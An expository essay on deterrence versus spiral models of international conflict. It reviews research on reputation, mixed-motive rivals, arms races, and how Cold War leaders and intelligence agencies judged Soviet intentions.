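According to the domino theory, Soviet leaders should have expected less resistance elsewhere after each American loss in the Third World. Ted Hopf (1994), in *Peripheral Visions*, examined the lessons they drew from Soviet gains in Vietnam, Angola, Ethiopia, Afghanistan, Iran and Nicaragua. He found that they inferred nothing from these cases about how the United States would behave in Europe or East Asia. According to an account of his work in The New Republic, the Soviets were surprised that the Americans had sacrificed so much in Vietnam for a goal of so little direct value to the United States.

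Hopf also studied Soviet losses and reached a more mixed verdict. He judged the Middle East between 1967 and 1980 "a boon for deterrence" but thought the case showed that the theory needed expanding.

Later evidence complicates his account of Vietnam. According to an essay at History News Network, Soviet archives leave little doubt that Moscow saw the American defeat as an excellent opportunity to press its advantage while Washington was badly divided at home. This does not fit the idea that Moscow learned nothing from Vietnam, but it is compatible with Hopf's finding if Soviet leaders expected the Americans to stay out of another Third World war but still defend Berlin.

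Jonathan Mercer doubted that backing down damages a reputation at all. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), he used psychology to argue that leaders attribute an adversary's firmness to its character but its retreat to circumstances, which may be different next time. A state could therefore gain a reputation for resolve among its enemies but not lose one.

Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) examines how leaders judged their opponents' threats during the crises of the 1930s and the Cold War. Press found no evidence that Nazi leaders, or American officials facing the Soviet Union, based their predictions on whether the other side had backed down before. These leaders considered whether their opponent had the power to carry out the threat and enough at stake to want to. The German cases are a particular problem for the deterrence model, because 1930s Germany is its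 standard example.

*Revisiting Reputation* offers two reasons why this method could miss the effect of reputation. First, a leader who says that Britain does not care much about an island may have reached that view by watching Britain give up other territories, even if he never mentions them. Second, past behavior should matter most before a crisis, when a government is deciding whether to start one. Once the crisis begins, troop movements and negotiations provide fresher evidence. Argentine officials talked about Suez and Rhodesia before they invaded the Falklands, but a historian who read only records from after the invasion would find no direct sign that Britain's reputation had mattered.

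This criticism is fair, but it makes the reputation argument harder to refute, because a leader's silence about the past no longer counts as evidence against it. A better test is whether states that back down face more challenges afterward.

### Counting the challenges

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested this with a database of 2,332 militarized disputes between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force to wars. For each pair of states in each year, they checked whether one started a dispute with the other. They gave the potential target a bad reputation if it had yielded in a past dispute without fighting, and a good one if it had fought and won. Both reputations faded to zero over ten years in their measure. They also controlled for other influences on conflict, such as military capability, alliances, distance and democracy.

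| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| State that yielded last year, compared with one that had not yielded in ten years | More than 2.5 times as high |
| Same comparison, allowing for how many disputes the target had recently been in | More than twice as high |
| Same comparison, leaving out the opponent that won the concession | About 60 percent higher |
| State that yielded over territory last year, facing a new challenge over territory | More than 15 times as high |
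| State with no military victory in ten years, compared with one that won last year | 50 percent higher |

These effects are large, but disputes are so rare that even a doubled risk is small for a given pair of states in any one year. The effect of yielding is slightly larger than the difference in risk between a pair with one full autocracy and a pair of full democracies. It is about as strong after the leader who yielded has left office.

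The results support a limited version of the domino theory. Other states notice when a country backs down, but they react less than the opponent that gained from it. Yielding in a dispute about something other than land had a much smaller effect on later challenges over land, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo could not rule out that it had no effect. An American retreat in one region might therefore encourage a similar challenge elsewhere, but the results give little reason to think it would endanger every other American commitment.

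These results are weaker evidence for the deterrence model as a whole. A state may yield because it is temporarily weak, and others may challenge it for the same reason. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared each pair of states with itself at different times, which rules out permanent differences between pairs but not temporary weakness that their measures miss. The figure for territory may also include disputes that the first concession did not settle. The database records whether a state sought territory but not whether it did so out of fear or ambition, so the results do not show whether concessions embolden expansionist states more than frightened ones.

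A laboratory experiment avoids the problem of hidden weakness. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, had volunteers play a game in which one defender faced a series of possible challengers. Players who had seen the defender back down were significantly more likely to challenge it than players who had not. This shows that people treat a retreat as a sign that the defender will back down again when they have little other information. Governments usually know far more about each other, which could make a single retreat less important.

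Even if backing down hurts a state's reputation, fighting may not protect it. Joshua Schwartz, in *Dovish Reputation Theory*, argues that a war can leave a country too weary to fight the next one, and that other states can see this. He used survey experiments with the public and with members of the British Parliament, party manifestos, data on disputes and two historical cases. He found that backing down does hurt a state's reputation, all else equal, but that fighting a war can reduce its future resolve. Vietnam may be an example. If Moscow saw an opportunity because the war had divided Americans, then years of fighting to protect America's reputation for resolve had helped to weaken it.

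Leaders' concern for reputation varies too much to be good evidence that reputation matters, though Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think it would be puzzling for leaders to care so much about it if it did not. Their own article, *What American Credibility Myth*, contrasts President Carter, who resisted calls to fight for reputation, with President Clinton, who invoked it repeatedly. In an experiment with more than 250 American national security officials, *Credibility, Organizational Politics, and Crisis Decision Making* (2024) found that diplomats based their advice on reputation while military officials based theirs on the available forces, so some of the concern evidently comes from a person's job.

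### When a resolute opponent is not enough

In 2003 Saddam Hussein did not give in to American threats, although the United States had carried out its earlier ones. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo point out that he had watched the United States leave Lebanon after marines were killed there in 1983, and that he doubted it would accept heavy casualties to remove him. But Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, in a reply at War on the Rocks, notes that he expected an American attack and chose to resist anyway. Both accounts can be right, since he could have believed the threat while doubting that the Americans would fight the war to the end.

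Lebow and Stein make a broader case against deterrence as the superpowers practiced it. They used newly declassified documents and interviews with Soviet and American officials to reconstruct decisions in the crises of 1962 and 1973. They argue that attempts to look strong helped provoke the challenge in both crises.

Before the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made nuclear threats and claimed a superiority the Soviet Union did not have. President Kennedy responded by speeding up the American buildup. Soviet officials later testified that this buildup, the American missiles in Turkey and American talk of superiority had made them feel less secure, and Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly in response. He had already decided to send them when Kennedy publicly warned him not to. The warning did not stop him, but it made it much harder for Kennedy to let the missiles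 stay.

In 1973 Egypt attacked Israel to regain the Sinai Peninsula. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, knew that Israel was stronger and was sure it would fight. But he was under intense pressure at home, had lost hope in diplomacy and expected the military balance to turn further against Egypt. Israel's purchase of new fighters and bombers, meant as a deterrent, persuaded him to attack sooner. Later in the war the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, threatened to intervene alone, and the United States put its forces on worldwide alert. Lebow and Stein found that Brezhnev had never intended to send troops, so the alert deterred nothing, and it angered and humiliated Soviet leaders.

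Lebow and Stein distinguish the strategy of deterrence, which used threats and buildups to gain an advantage, from its reality, the knowledge that nuclear war would be a catastrophe for both sides. They do not conclude that deterrence was useless. In 1962 the United States could use about 3,500 nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union, which could use at most 350 against the United States. McNamara recalled a CIA estimate that perhaps thirty Soviet warheads would get through in a retaliatory strike. He said this was enough to deter Washington from using its superiority, as supporters of finite deterrence would have predicted.

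Lebow and Stein's two crises cannot show how often firmness keeps the peace, because when firmness prevents a challenge there is no crisis to study. Their evidence is therefore compatible with the finding that states which back down face more challenges on average. But it counts against the advice to be unyielding in every case. Sadat did not think Israel was weak, and another display of Israeli strength would probably have given him more reason to hurry.

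## What if a rival is both frightened and expansionist?

Neither model fits Sadat well. He wanted land that Israel held, and would have wanted it even if Egypt had felt safe. He also feared that the military balance was turning against him. Israel therefore faced a neighbor that was both dissatisfied and afraid, although many people would say that Egypt was only taking back its own territory.

Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, objected that Jervis's two models leave out states that have both motives. Each model makes one assumption about the rival's ambition and another about its fear. In the deterrence model the rival is ambitious but feels safe, because it knows that its opponent has no wish to attack. In the spiral model the rival is afraid but not ambitious. A state could also have both traits or neither, which makes four types, and each calls for a different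 policy:

| | Would not expand if safe | Would expand even if safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Feels safe** | Neither trait. Leave it alone, since a buildup could only frighten it. | The deterrence model's rival. Deter it by building up strength and making resolve clear. |
| **Feels threatened** | The spiral model's rival. Reassure it with restraint, defensive arms and agreed limits. | The mixed state. Deter it without making it feel less safe, if any policy can do both. |

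Glaser prefers the word "greedy" to "expansionist" because a state may also expand out of fear, for instance when it seizes a buffer. Evidence that Germany wanted to expand and started the war in 1914 on purpose therefore does not refute the spiral model, he points out, unless it also shows that fear was not the reason.

Both traits come in degrees, and one can produce the other. A government that starts out ambitious may become genuinely afraid. It may justify a conquest as self-defense and come to believe its own justification. Or it may not realize that its conquests drove its neighbors into an alliance, and conclude that they are encircling it for no reason.

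### Why the mixed state is the hardest to deal with

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a war would do a rival 6 units of harm, and that the rival attacks when its motives for attacking add up to more than 6. A purely expansionist rival values the likely gains at 8 if its neighbor is weakly armed and at 4 if its neighbor is well armed. A purely frightened rival does not value gains, but it may want to strike before its neighbor does. That motive is worth 7 if the neighbor's arms could support an invasion and only 1 otherwise. A mixed rival has both motives.

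| Rival | Neighbor shows restraint | Neighbor builds arms that can also attack | Neighbor builds purely defensive arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansionist only | 8: attacks | 4: keeps the peace | 4: keeps the peace |
| Frightened only | 1: keeps the peace | 7: attacks | 1: keeps the peace |
| Mixed | 8 + 1 = 9: attacks | 4 + 7 = 11: attacks | 4 + 1 = 5: keeps the peace |

A rival that is both frightened and expansionist attacks if restraint tempts it or if ordinary firmness frightens it. It belongs in the row of Van Evera's table where rewards and threats both make a rival behave worse. Real motives may not combine so simply, but fear does make a state harder to deter. Glaser gives several reasons: frightened states are less willing to compromise, take more confrontational positions in crises, and have more reason to start a war now if they expect to be weaker later.

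Purely defensive arms solve the problem in the table, but they are not always available. Glaser (2024) suggests in *Fear Factor* that Russia may be a mixed state, which acted against Ukraine both because it believed Ukraine should be part of Russia and because it felt threatened by NATO's expansion. If so, the West probably never had a good way to prevent the invasion. Giving up on enlarging NATO might only have delayed it, while admitting Ukraine would have made Russia less secure. NATO promised in 2008 that Ukraine would eventually join, but did not admit it. Glaser thinks this may have been the worst choice, since it could frighten Russia without protecting Ukraine.

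This reading depends on disputed judgments about Russia. Some analysts think its complaints about NATO were a pretext, which would make it purely expansionist. Others think NATO caused the fear that led to the war. Glaser's argument is mainly useful against people on either side who assume that evidence for one motive is evidence against the other.

Weapons that could only defend Taiwan would still alarm China, because they might make the island more willing to declare independence and would make it harder for China to coerce or invade it. Chinese officials regard Taiwan as part of their country, so they consider unification a matter of security. Two observers could therefore agree on what China would do about Taiwan and still disagree about whether to call China frightened or expansionist.

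A country may also be mixed because its leaders disagree. In his 1992 article, Glaser argued that foreign pressure can change a rival's policy by changing which faction is in charge, even if no individual leader changes his mind. A neighbor's buildup usually helps the hard-liners, who can say they were right about the danger. The moderates can reply that the neighbor is only reacting to what the hard-liners did earlier. But Glaser doubts that they can sustain this argument unless the neighbor soon answers their restraint with its own.

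### Fear that concessions cannot relieve

Some states that are not expansionist are very hard to reassure. Jervis used the term "deep security dilemma" for a situation in which both sides might give up expansion in return for safety, but no available arrangement would make both safe.

In the simplest case, each side feels safe only with the larger army. Suppose each insists on a margin of 10 percent. If one has 100 divisions, the other needs 110, and then the first needs 121. No pair of armies will satisfy both, even if both governments would gladly renounce conquest. Jervis also mentions new technology, events that neither side controls, and the fear that the other is gaining power too quickly.

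Some leaders believe that a state must either grow or decline. Jervis quotes a minister of Catherine the Great, the eighteenth-century Russian empress, who said, "That which stops growing begins to rot." A government that believes this would not feel secure even with a guarantee of its existing borders.

In an ordinary security dilemma, two governments could greatly improve their relations by coming to understand each other. Jervis writes that they have no such opportunity in a deep security dilemma, and he thought the Cold War was at least partly a deep one.

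Henry Kissinger, the historian who later became American secretary of state, made a similar argument about revolutionary regimes in *A World Restored*, his book on European diplomacy after Napoleon. He accepted that a revolutionary power may sincerely feel threatened. But every state feels threatened to some extent, and a revolutionary power differs from the others because nothing can reassure it. It would feel safe only after neutralizing its opponents, which would leave them with no safety. In the table above, its fear would stay at 7 whatever its neighbor did.

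Jervis concluded that trying to conciliate a state that is both frightened and expansionist would be as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor, and that its defensive motives make no difference. A government that has correctly decided that its rival is acting out of fear therefore can't adopt the usual policy of conciliation without first asking what, if anything, would make the rival less afraid.

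The argument is also easy to abuse, because a government that dislikes making concessions can claim, without having tried, that its rival cannot be reassured. And a deep security dilemma need not be permanent, since it depends partly on what leaders think they need. According to Jervis, mutual security became possible in the nuclear arms race once leaders on both sides were willing to give up hope of superiority.

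### Choosing without knowing the rival's type

A simple calculation shows how sure a government needs to be that its rival is expansionist before it chooses firmness. Suppose the rival is either expansionist, with probability p, or frightened, with probability 1 − p, and the government can be firm or restrained.

Firmness toward a frightened rival costs F, the damage from an arms race or war that restraint would have avoided. Restraint toward an expansionist rival costs R, the losses that firmness would have prevented. The right policy costs nothing extra. The expected cost of firmness is then (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of restraint is p × R. Firmness is better when

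p > F / (F + R).

These numbers are only illustrations. If F is 1 and R is 9, the break-even point is 0.1, meaning firmness is better whenever the probability that the rival is expansionist is above 0.1, so a government that is 85 percent sure its rival is peaceful should still be firm. If F and R are equal, the break-even point is 0.5. If F is 9 and R is 1, perhaps because a spiral could end in nuclear war while the rival's demands are minor, the break-even point rises to 0.9.

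People can agree about a rival's intentions and still disagree about policy, which qualifies Jervis's claim that people disagreed about Cold War policy because they disagreed about Soviet intentions. Suppose two officials both see a 30 percent chance that a rival is expansionist. One thinks mistaken restraint would do nine times as much harm as mistaken firmness, so he recommends firmness. The other thinks the two mistakes would be equally harmful, so she recommends restraint.

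In this calculation, the common advice to assume the worst amounts to setting p at 1 whatever the evidence, so the cost of frightening a peaceful rival drops out of the decision. Glaser objects in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that assuming the worst can lead a state to adopt policies that are too provocative. A very high R is a good reason to be firm even when p is low, but the state should still take F into account.

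The formula has no category for a rival that is both frightened and expansionist. If the government counts such a rival as expansionist, firmness appears to do no harm. But suppose firmness toward this rival really does the government 5 units of harm and restraint does 6. Firmness is still the better choice, but the formula misses the 5 units of harm it does. A regime that nothing can reassure causes the opposite problem. It is frightened, but restraint toward it is dangerous, so for this calculation it belongs with the expansionists.

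Governments can also combine strength with reassurance, for instance by building up their defenses while offering to limit their offensive weapons. Let F and R both be 6, and suppose that the combined policy leads to a loss of 2 against either kind of rival. The combined policy is then the best choice when p is between one-third and two-thirds, while pure firmness is better above that range and pure restraint is better below it. Glaser notes that a state unsure about its rival may need the same policy as a state that knows its rival is mixed, although these are different problems.

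Finally, the formula assumes the government chooses only once. Suppose again that F and R are both 6, but the government can try restraint for a year, see how the rival reacts, and then change course. If the trial leads to a loss of only 2 against an expansionist rival and reveals what the rival wants, its expected loss is 2p. Immediate and permanent firmness has an expected loss of 6 × (1 − p), so firmness is better only when p is above 0.75, instead of 0.5. The trial is much less attractive if the government cannot take back what it gave up, as with the Czech border fortifications, or if an expansionist rival can hide its aims by behaving well for a year.

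### Arms races without misunderstanding

All these calculations assume the government is unsure what its rival wants. The Stanford political scientist James Fearon has shown that two states can end up with expensive arsenals even if each knows exactly what the other wants.

Fearon's *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) studies a game in which two identical states can each add one unit of arms per round. Each then sees what the other has built and decides whether to attack. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if its advantage in arms is large enough. Each state would take the other's land if it could do so without losing much, and both know this.

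Suppose an attacker needs 1.5 times as many arms as the defender. If two states have two units each, either could build a third while the other does not and win with a three-to-two advantage, so both keep building. At three units each, one more would give only a four-to-three advantage, which is not enough, so they stop and the peace holds. If an attacker needs a two-to-one advantage, they stop at two units each. If it needs only 1.1 to one, they stop at 11 each, and if equal numbers are enough, they never stop.

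Unlike the states in a deep security dilemma, these two can both be safe, but only by spending on arms. Better understanding would not reduce that spending, because they already understand each other, but better inspection might. In a version of the game where the outcome of a war is less certain, the stable level of arms is lower when each state detects the other's building sooner. It is higher when conquest is more valuable, war is cheaper or offense has more of an advantage. If reaching a stable level would cost too much, the states fight at the outset.

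These states need very little expansionist ambition to arm. Suppose that each has an income of 100 a year, a unit of arms costs 10, and leaders value next year's income at 95 percent of this year's. If victory were certain, a permanent gain worth about half of one percent of the rival's income would repay the cost of an extra unit of arms. By Jervis's standard, taking a gain at so low a cost would not make a state expansionist. Many security-seeking states could therefore end up in this arms race.

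Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, describes another way for arms to become costly when uncertainty is not the cause:

1. One state buys arms to deter the other.
2. It has less money left to spend on anything else, so peace is worth less to it and war looks less bad by comparison.
3. The other state now needs more arms to deter it.
4. Peace becomes worth less to the other state too, so the first state needs still more arms.

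In this model, arms also help a state get its way in other disputes, so both sides have another reason to buy them. The two sides can agree to limit the competition, but only as long as neither would then prefer to attack.

Fearon's work shows that an arms race is weak evidence of a misunderstanding and that the size of a state's arsenal is a poor guide to its aims, though it does not show that spirals are rare. In his 2011 game, a state that wants only security arms more, on average, than an expansionist rival. It needs weapons to deter an attack, while the expansionist state has little reason to buy a large army it will not be able to use. In a correction to the later article, Fearon (2018) similarly reports that if one state comes to value territory more, the other's level of arms tends to rise. An observer who only counted weapons might therefore mistake the frightened state for the aggressor.

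## What evidence could show which model fits, and how did Cold War analysts judge?

A rival's actions often reveal no more about its motives than a count of its weapons does. In his essay on the Cold War, Jervis pointed out that the same threat, buildup or invasion can come from fear or from ambition. He added that if behavior alone showed the motive, governments caught in a security dilemma would presumably recognize it and look for ways to manage it.

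Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that an analyst thinks a rival is equally likely to be expansionist or frightened, and the rival then deploys more missiles. If an expansionist state would do this 90 percent of the time and a frightened one 80 percent, the probability that the rival is expansionist rises only from 50 to 53 percent. Suppose instead that the rival passes up an easy chance to seize a neighbor's land. If an expansionist state would pass it up 20 percent of the time and a frightened one 70 percent, the probability falls from 50 to 22 percent. The missile deployment may be more alarming, but the analyst learns much less from it because both kinds of state would probably have done it.

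### Six tests

An analyst therefore needs evidence on which the two models make different predictions. Six questions about the rival meet that standard, at least in principle:

| Question about the rival | Spiral model's prediction | Deterrence model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| What do its leaders say in private? | They fear attack and describe their own moves as protection. | They discuss what they can gain, and mention fear mainly in public. |
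| Does it take cheap chances to expand? | It passes many of them up, unless the gain would make it safer. | It takes them. |
| How does it respond to a concession? | It relaxes or offers something in return. | It demands more. |
| What are its forces for? | They are for holding territory, if such forces are available. | They are for attacking. |
| Do its leaders regret the rivalry? | They do, and they look for ways out. | They regret only their setbacks, and use talks to gain time. |
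| Would safety satisfy it? | Yes. | No, it wants more than safety requires. |

Private records are usually the best evidence, because leaders have less reason to mislead their colleagues than the public. Jervis thought scholars needed archives to find out whether the Cold War was a security dilemma. If it was, the records should show that fear of exploitation blocked settlements more than the actual disagreements did. But the Soviet records he discusses are often vague about how much leaders feared the West. Leaders' later accounts are even less reliable. Nixon and Kissinger later claimed that détente, the easing of tensions in the 1970s, had been meant to gain time until Americans were willing to compete again, but they had given different reasons for it while in office.

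Judging a state by whether it takes easy opportunities for gain can mislead in both directions. Almost any state will take a gain that requires little risk or effort, so taking one proves little. A state that passes one up may expect resistance. Stalin did not exploit his opportunity in Greece after the Second World War, but Jervis notes that he mainly showed restraint when he expected a strong Western response. Outsiders may also misjudge which opportunities looked easy to the state. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, Western leaders concluded that Stalin would run high risks to expand. It now seems clear that he approved the invasion only because he was sure the United States would not resist.

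A concession is closer to an experiment, since the analyst can see how the rival responds. In 1946 the Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov privately told an American journalist that Western concessions would only lead to more demands, as the deterrence model predicts. But a frightened state may also respond badly at first because it suspects a trick. Historians who blame the United States for the Cold War apply the same test to Washington, pointing out that when Mikhail Gorbachev made concessions in the late 1980s, the Americans kept asking for more until the Soviet bloc collapsed. Jervis thinks American leaders sought such gains mainly out of fear, so even repeated demands do not prove that a state would expand if it felt safe.

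Military posture can reveal more about a country's generals than about its leaders' aims. The Soviet army in Eastern Europe was much larger than it needed to be to control the region, and its plans called for an offensive. Western leaders who looked at this posture felt they had to assume the worst. Yet Jervis found no reason to believe that Soviet leaders seriously considered an unprovoked, all-out attack after 1950. He thinks the offensive posture survived because few civilian leaders knew much about it and because Leonid Brezhnev and his immediate successors avoided challenging the military.

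Regret is hard to interpret because leaders can regret a policy's results without giving up its aims. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev told a closed party meeting that Soviet pressure had driven Turkey and Iran toward the United States and Britain, and he called this "literally a stupidity." He did not explain whether the Soviet Union should have wanted less from its neighbors or pursued the same aims more skillfully. Proposals to end a rivalry can be equally ambiguous. According to the historian Kenneth Osgood, whom Jervis cites, President Eisenhower meant many of his diplomatic initiatives to persuade Western publics that America was peaceful, rather than to reach reasonable settlements.

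Whether a state seems to want more than its safety requires can depend on how far back an analyst traces its motives. Jervis read recent scholarship as suggesting that Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to strengthen his hand against the West in Berlin, which makes the move look offensive. But Khrushchev wanted to change the situation in Berlin partly to prop up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany, and those goals look defensive. An analyst who stops at the Berlin motive will choose the deterrence model, but may choose the spiral model after considering why Khrushchev wanted change in Berlin.

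Any one of these tests can mislead, but each does so for a different reason, so an analyst can be more confident when several agree.

### Inferring aims from newspaper reports

During the Cold War, scholars outside government had almost no private records from either side. Gamson and Modigliani (1971), in *Untangling the Cold War*, tried to learn more from public behavior by studying long sequences of action and reaction instead of single events.

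They treated the Cold War as an interaction between two coalitions, East and West. Their coders read New York Times articles from 1946 to 1963 and classified each side's actions toward the other as conciliatory, neutral or "refractory" (roughly, uncooperative). They rated each action's importance by the story's position on the front page and the size of its headline. They then combined the classifications and importance ratings into a score for how belligerent or accommodating each coalition had been.

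Gamson and Modigliani then tested the theories of leading writers on the Cold War against these data. The data fitted neither the "traditionalists", who blamed an aggressive Soviet Union, nor the "revisionists", who blamed the West. Gamson and Modigliani concluded that both coalitions mainly wanted to keep what they had and were equally responsible for the conflict. Each thought the other was an opportunist bent on expansion, and wrongly believed that its own limited aims were clear to the other. This is very close to the spiral model, in which each side also assumes that its peaceful intentions are plain to everyone.

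In his review of Gamson and Modigliani's book, the political scientist Jan Triska admired the method but thought the source was biased. He objected that a study of interaction needs evidence from both sides. The size of a New York Times headline shows what American editors thought was important. Gamson and Modigliani had found a high correlation between the newspaper's coverage and translated articles from the Soviet press, but Triska still thought they needed Soviet data. He was fairly certain, however, that such data would confirm their conclusions.

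Better newspapers on either side still could not have reported secret actions, such as American covert operations or Stalin's approval of the Korean invasion, until those actions came to light. More fundamentally, an expansionist state that expects resistance will behave cautiously, much like a state that wants only to keep what it has. Jervis, who later had access to some of the Soviet records that Gamson and Modigliani lacked, concluded that Soviet leaders were unwilling to risk what they had already achieved, but that they did "want, expect, and seek more". Such leaders could have behaved as cautiously as the newspapers reported without having the limited aims that Gamson and Modigliani inferred.

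### What leaders and intelligence agencies relied on

Even with secret intelligence, officials who saw the same evidence disagreed about Soviet aims. Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) examines what officials based such judgments on, covering British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union under President Carter and during President Reagan's second term. In an article from the same research, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Yarhi-Milo reports drawing on interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports.

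She considered whether officials judge a rival by the size of its forces, its military doctrine, or costly actions such as invading a neighbor or signing a binding treaty. According to *Summary and Implications*, the book's closing chapter, none of these explained the three cases as well as her own theory, called selective attention. In this theory, leaders notice evidence that is vivid or fits their own ideas of how the world works, while intelligence agencies rely on whatever they know best, usually the rival's weapons.

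When Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia expel a Somali army in 1978, Carter's two main foreign policy advisers disagreed about Soviet intentions. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, thought the Soviet Union had a larger design, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought it was only exploiting an opportunity. That February, Brzezinski sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behavior into benign, neutral and malignant. The table left out Soviet military power, even though Brzezinski was the administration's leading hawk and the American defense establishment was worried about a Soviet buildup.

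Carter still saw the Soviet Union as opportunistic until it invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. He said the invasion had changed his opinion of its ultimate goals more than anything else it had done since he took office. Yarhi-Milo thinks the reason was partly personal. Carter had met Brezhnev in Vienna six months earlier and believed they had reached an understanding, so he felt betrayed. Vance did not change his mind and considered the invasion mainly defensive.

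Over four summits between 1985 and 1988, Reagan came to regard Gorbachev as a friend. Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, also gave weight to Gorbachev's actions, especially the withdrawal from Afghanistan and his proposal for competitive elections. By mid-1988 both men believed that Soviet aims had changed. But Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense until 1987, wrote in 1990 that neither the withdrawal nor a treaty on American terms to eliminate medium-range missiles meant that Moscow had given up its "long-term aggressive designs".

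In their joint assessments, called National Intelligence Estimates, the intelligence agencies instead inferred Soviet aims mainly from Soviet military strength. In 1978, they predicted that Moscow would remain assertive as long as it thought it was growing stronger and the West weaker. They described Gorbachev's initiatives as tactical throughout 1987 and 1988, and did not revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan did. Even in an estimate published five days after the fall of the Berlin Wall, they warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

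Part of the agencies' reasoning was circular. To predict how many weapons the Soviet Union would build, analysts made assumptions about its intentions. They then used the predicted weapons as evidence of those intentions. Because they also overestimated Soviet strategic forces in the 1980s, this method led them to overstate Soviet hostility.

Relying on personal impressions helped Reagan notice a real change sooner than the agencies did, but it badly misled Neville Chamberlain. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote that Hitler seemed to be "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Rivals choose what to reveal in a private conversation, even though it can feel like access to their private records.

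Yarhi-Milo found that leaders paid little attention to whether a rival's forces were offensive or defensive. This casts doubt on the idea that states can easily reassure each other through their choice of weapons. If it is generally true, a state could adopt a purely defensive posture and the rival's leaders might hardly notice. However, she studied only how Western democracies judged dictatorships, because other governments' records were too limited, and she did not try to determine which officials were right about their adversaries.

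### Team B

By the mid-1970s, some American critics believed the CIA was underestimating the Soviet threat. In the 1960s the agency had predicted that the Soviet Union would deploy fewer missiles than it did. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, allowed groups of outside experts to study the same secret intelligence as the agency's analysts and write competing assessments. The best known of these groups, usually called Team B, examined Soviet strategic objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it, and its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, and Paul Wolfowitz, later a deputy secretary of defense.

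Team B accused CIA analysts of "mirror-imaging", which means assuming that the other side thinks like one's own. American strategists generally believed nobody could win a nuclear war, and Team B thought the analysts had wrongly attributed this belief to Soviet leaders. It wanted analysts to rely less on technical data about weapons and more on Soviet military writings, communist ideology and Russian history. Team B concluded from these sources that Soviet leaders did not accept mutual deterrence. It believed they were seeking superiority, wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and were using détente to further these aims.

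The warning about mirror-imaging was sensible, and Team B was right that weapons alone are weak evidence of intentions. But military writings are also ambiguous. Officers are supposed to plan how to win any war that breaks out, and they may do so even when their government is determined to avoid one.

Team B also treated missing evidence as a possible sign of danger. The United States had found no working Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound. Because the Soviet Union had put considerable effort into the problem, Team B suggested that it might already have deployed such a system without the Americans knowing. This was possible, but if finding a system would have shown that the Soviet Union was dangerous, failing to find one should have been at least slightly reassuring. Otherwise, the search could not test whether the Soviet Union was dangerous.

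Several of Team B's claims about weapons turned out to be wrong. It predicted that the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had about 235. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had barely grown since 1976, the year Team B warned of a Soviet drive for superiority. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst and diplomat, judged in *Watching the Bear* (2003), a CIA collection on the agency's analysis of the Soviet Union, that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimates had been mistaken. Pipes continued to defend Team B's work.

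Later evidence about Soviet aims is more mixed. Jervis concluded that after the mid-1960s, leaders on both sides feared inferiority and did not seek nuclear superiority for political leverage. Soviet leaders understood that a nuclear war would be an unimaginable disaster. This contradicts Team B's central claim. But Jervis also found that Soviet leaders expected communism to spread and believed they had a duty to help it, so Team B had better grounds for thinking that they were dissatisfied with the existing order. It was wrong to infer from this ambition that they were preparing to win a nuclear war.

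Other Americans had more practical reasons to exaggerate the threat. Politicians could win votes by promising to close a gap with the Soviet Union, and arms makers could win contracts.

### Does power make a threat look larger?

Officials may also overestimate threats because their own country is strong. Caleb Pomeroy argues in *The Damocles Delusion* (2025) that power makes a state feel less safe, contrary to what most theories of international politics assume. Psychologists have found that people who feel powerful pay less attention to others and rely more on intuition. Pomeroy therefore expected officials of powerful states to rely more on stereotypes and existing suspicions, and to see more threats as a result.

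He tested this on 300 volumes of *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's published collection of diplomatic records. The volumes cover 1945 to 1988 and contain more than 142 million words from memos, cables and other documents, many of them once secret.

The analysis worked as follows:

1. A computer program recorded which words appeared within six words of each other.
2. It used these counts to give every word a position in a space of 300 dimensions. Words that appeared in similar company ended up pointing in similar directions.
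3. Pomeroy combined "us", "we" and "our" with words such as "strong" and "power" to represent American strength. He combined them with words such as "weak" and "unable" to represent American weakness.
4. He measured how close each group was to words that represented a hostile Soviet Union, China or Viet Cong, the communist force in South Vietnam. The measure, cosine similarity, runs from −1 to 1.
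5. He subtracted the result for weakness from the result for strength. A positive difference means that officials associated the threat more with American strength.

The difference was positive and statistically significant for all three adversaries, though each was below 0.1. Words for American strength were also closer than words for weakness to terms such as "feel" and "instinct", by 0.048 (90 percent confidence interval 0.040 to 0.059). When Pomeroy held these intuitive terms constant, the link between strength and threat became significantly weaker, as his theory predicts. These numbers don't measure how much more threatened officials felt, but their direction is the opposite of what the standard assumption predicts.

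A National Security Council meeting in March 1970 illustrates the pattern. President Nixon called the United States "the first nation in the world in strength". In the same discussion, David Packard, a senior defense official, worried that new Soviet weapons could put American missiles, bombers and cities in danger.

A simpler explanation for such passages is that officials discussing a threat naturally discuss what their country could do about it. Words for danger and strength may therefore appear together even if strength does not cause fear. Pomeroy ran experiments to address this possibility. In one, 1,434 American adults imagined leading a country whose neighbor might be developing nuclear weapons. All read that if the neighbor built the weapons, there was a 10 percent chance it would eventually use them to attack. On a seven-point scale, participants who led a much more powerful country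 rated the neighbor's intentions 0.24 points more aggressive than participants who led a much weaker one did.

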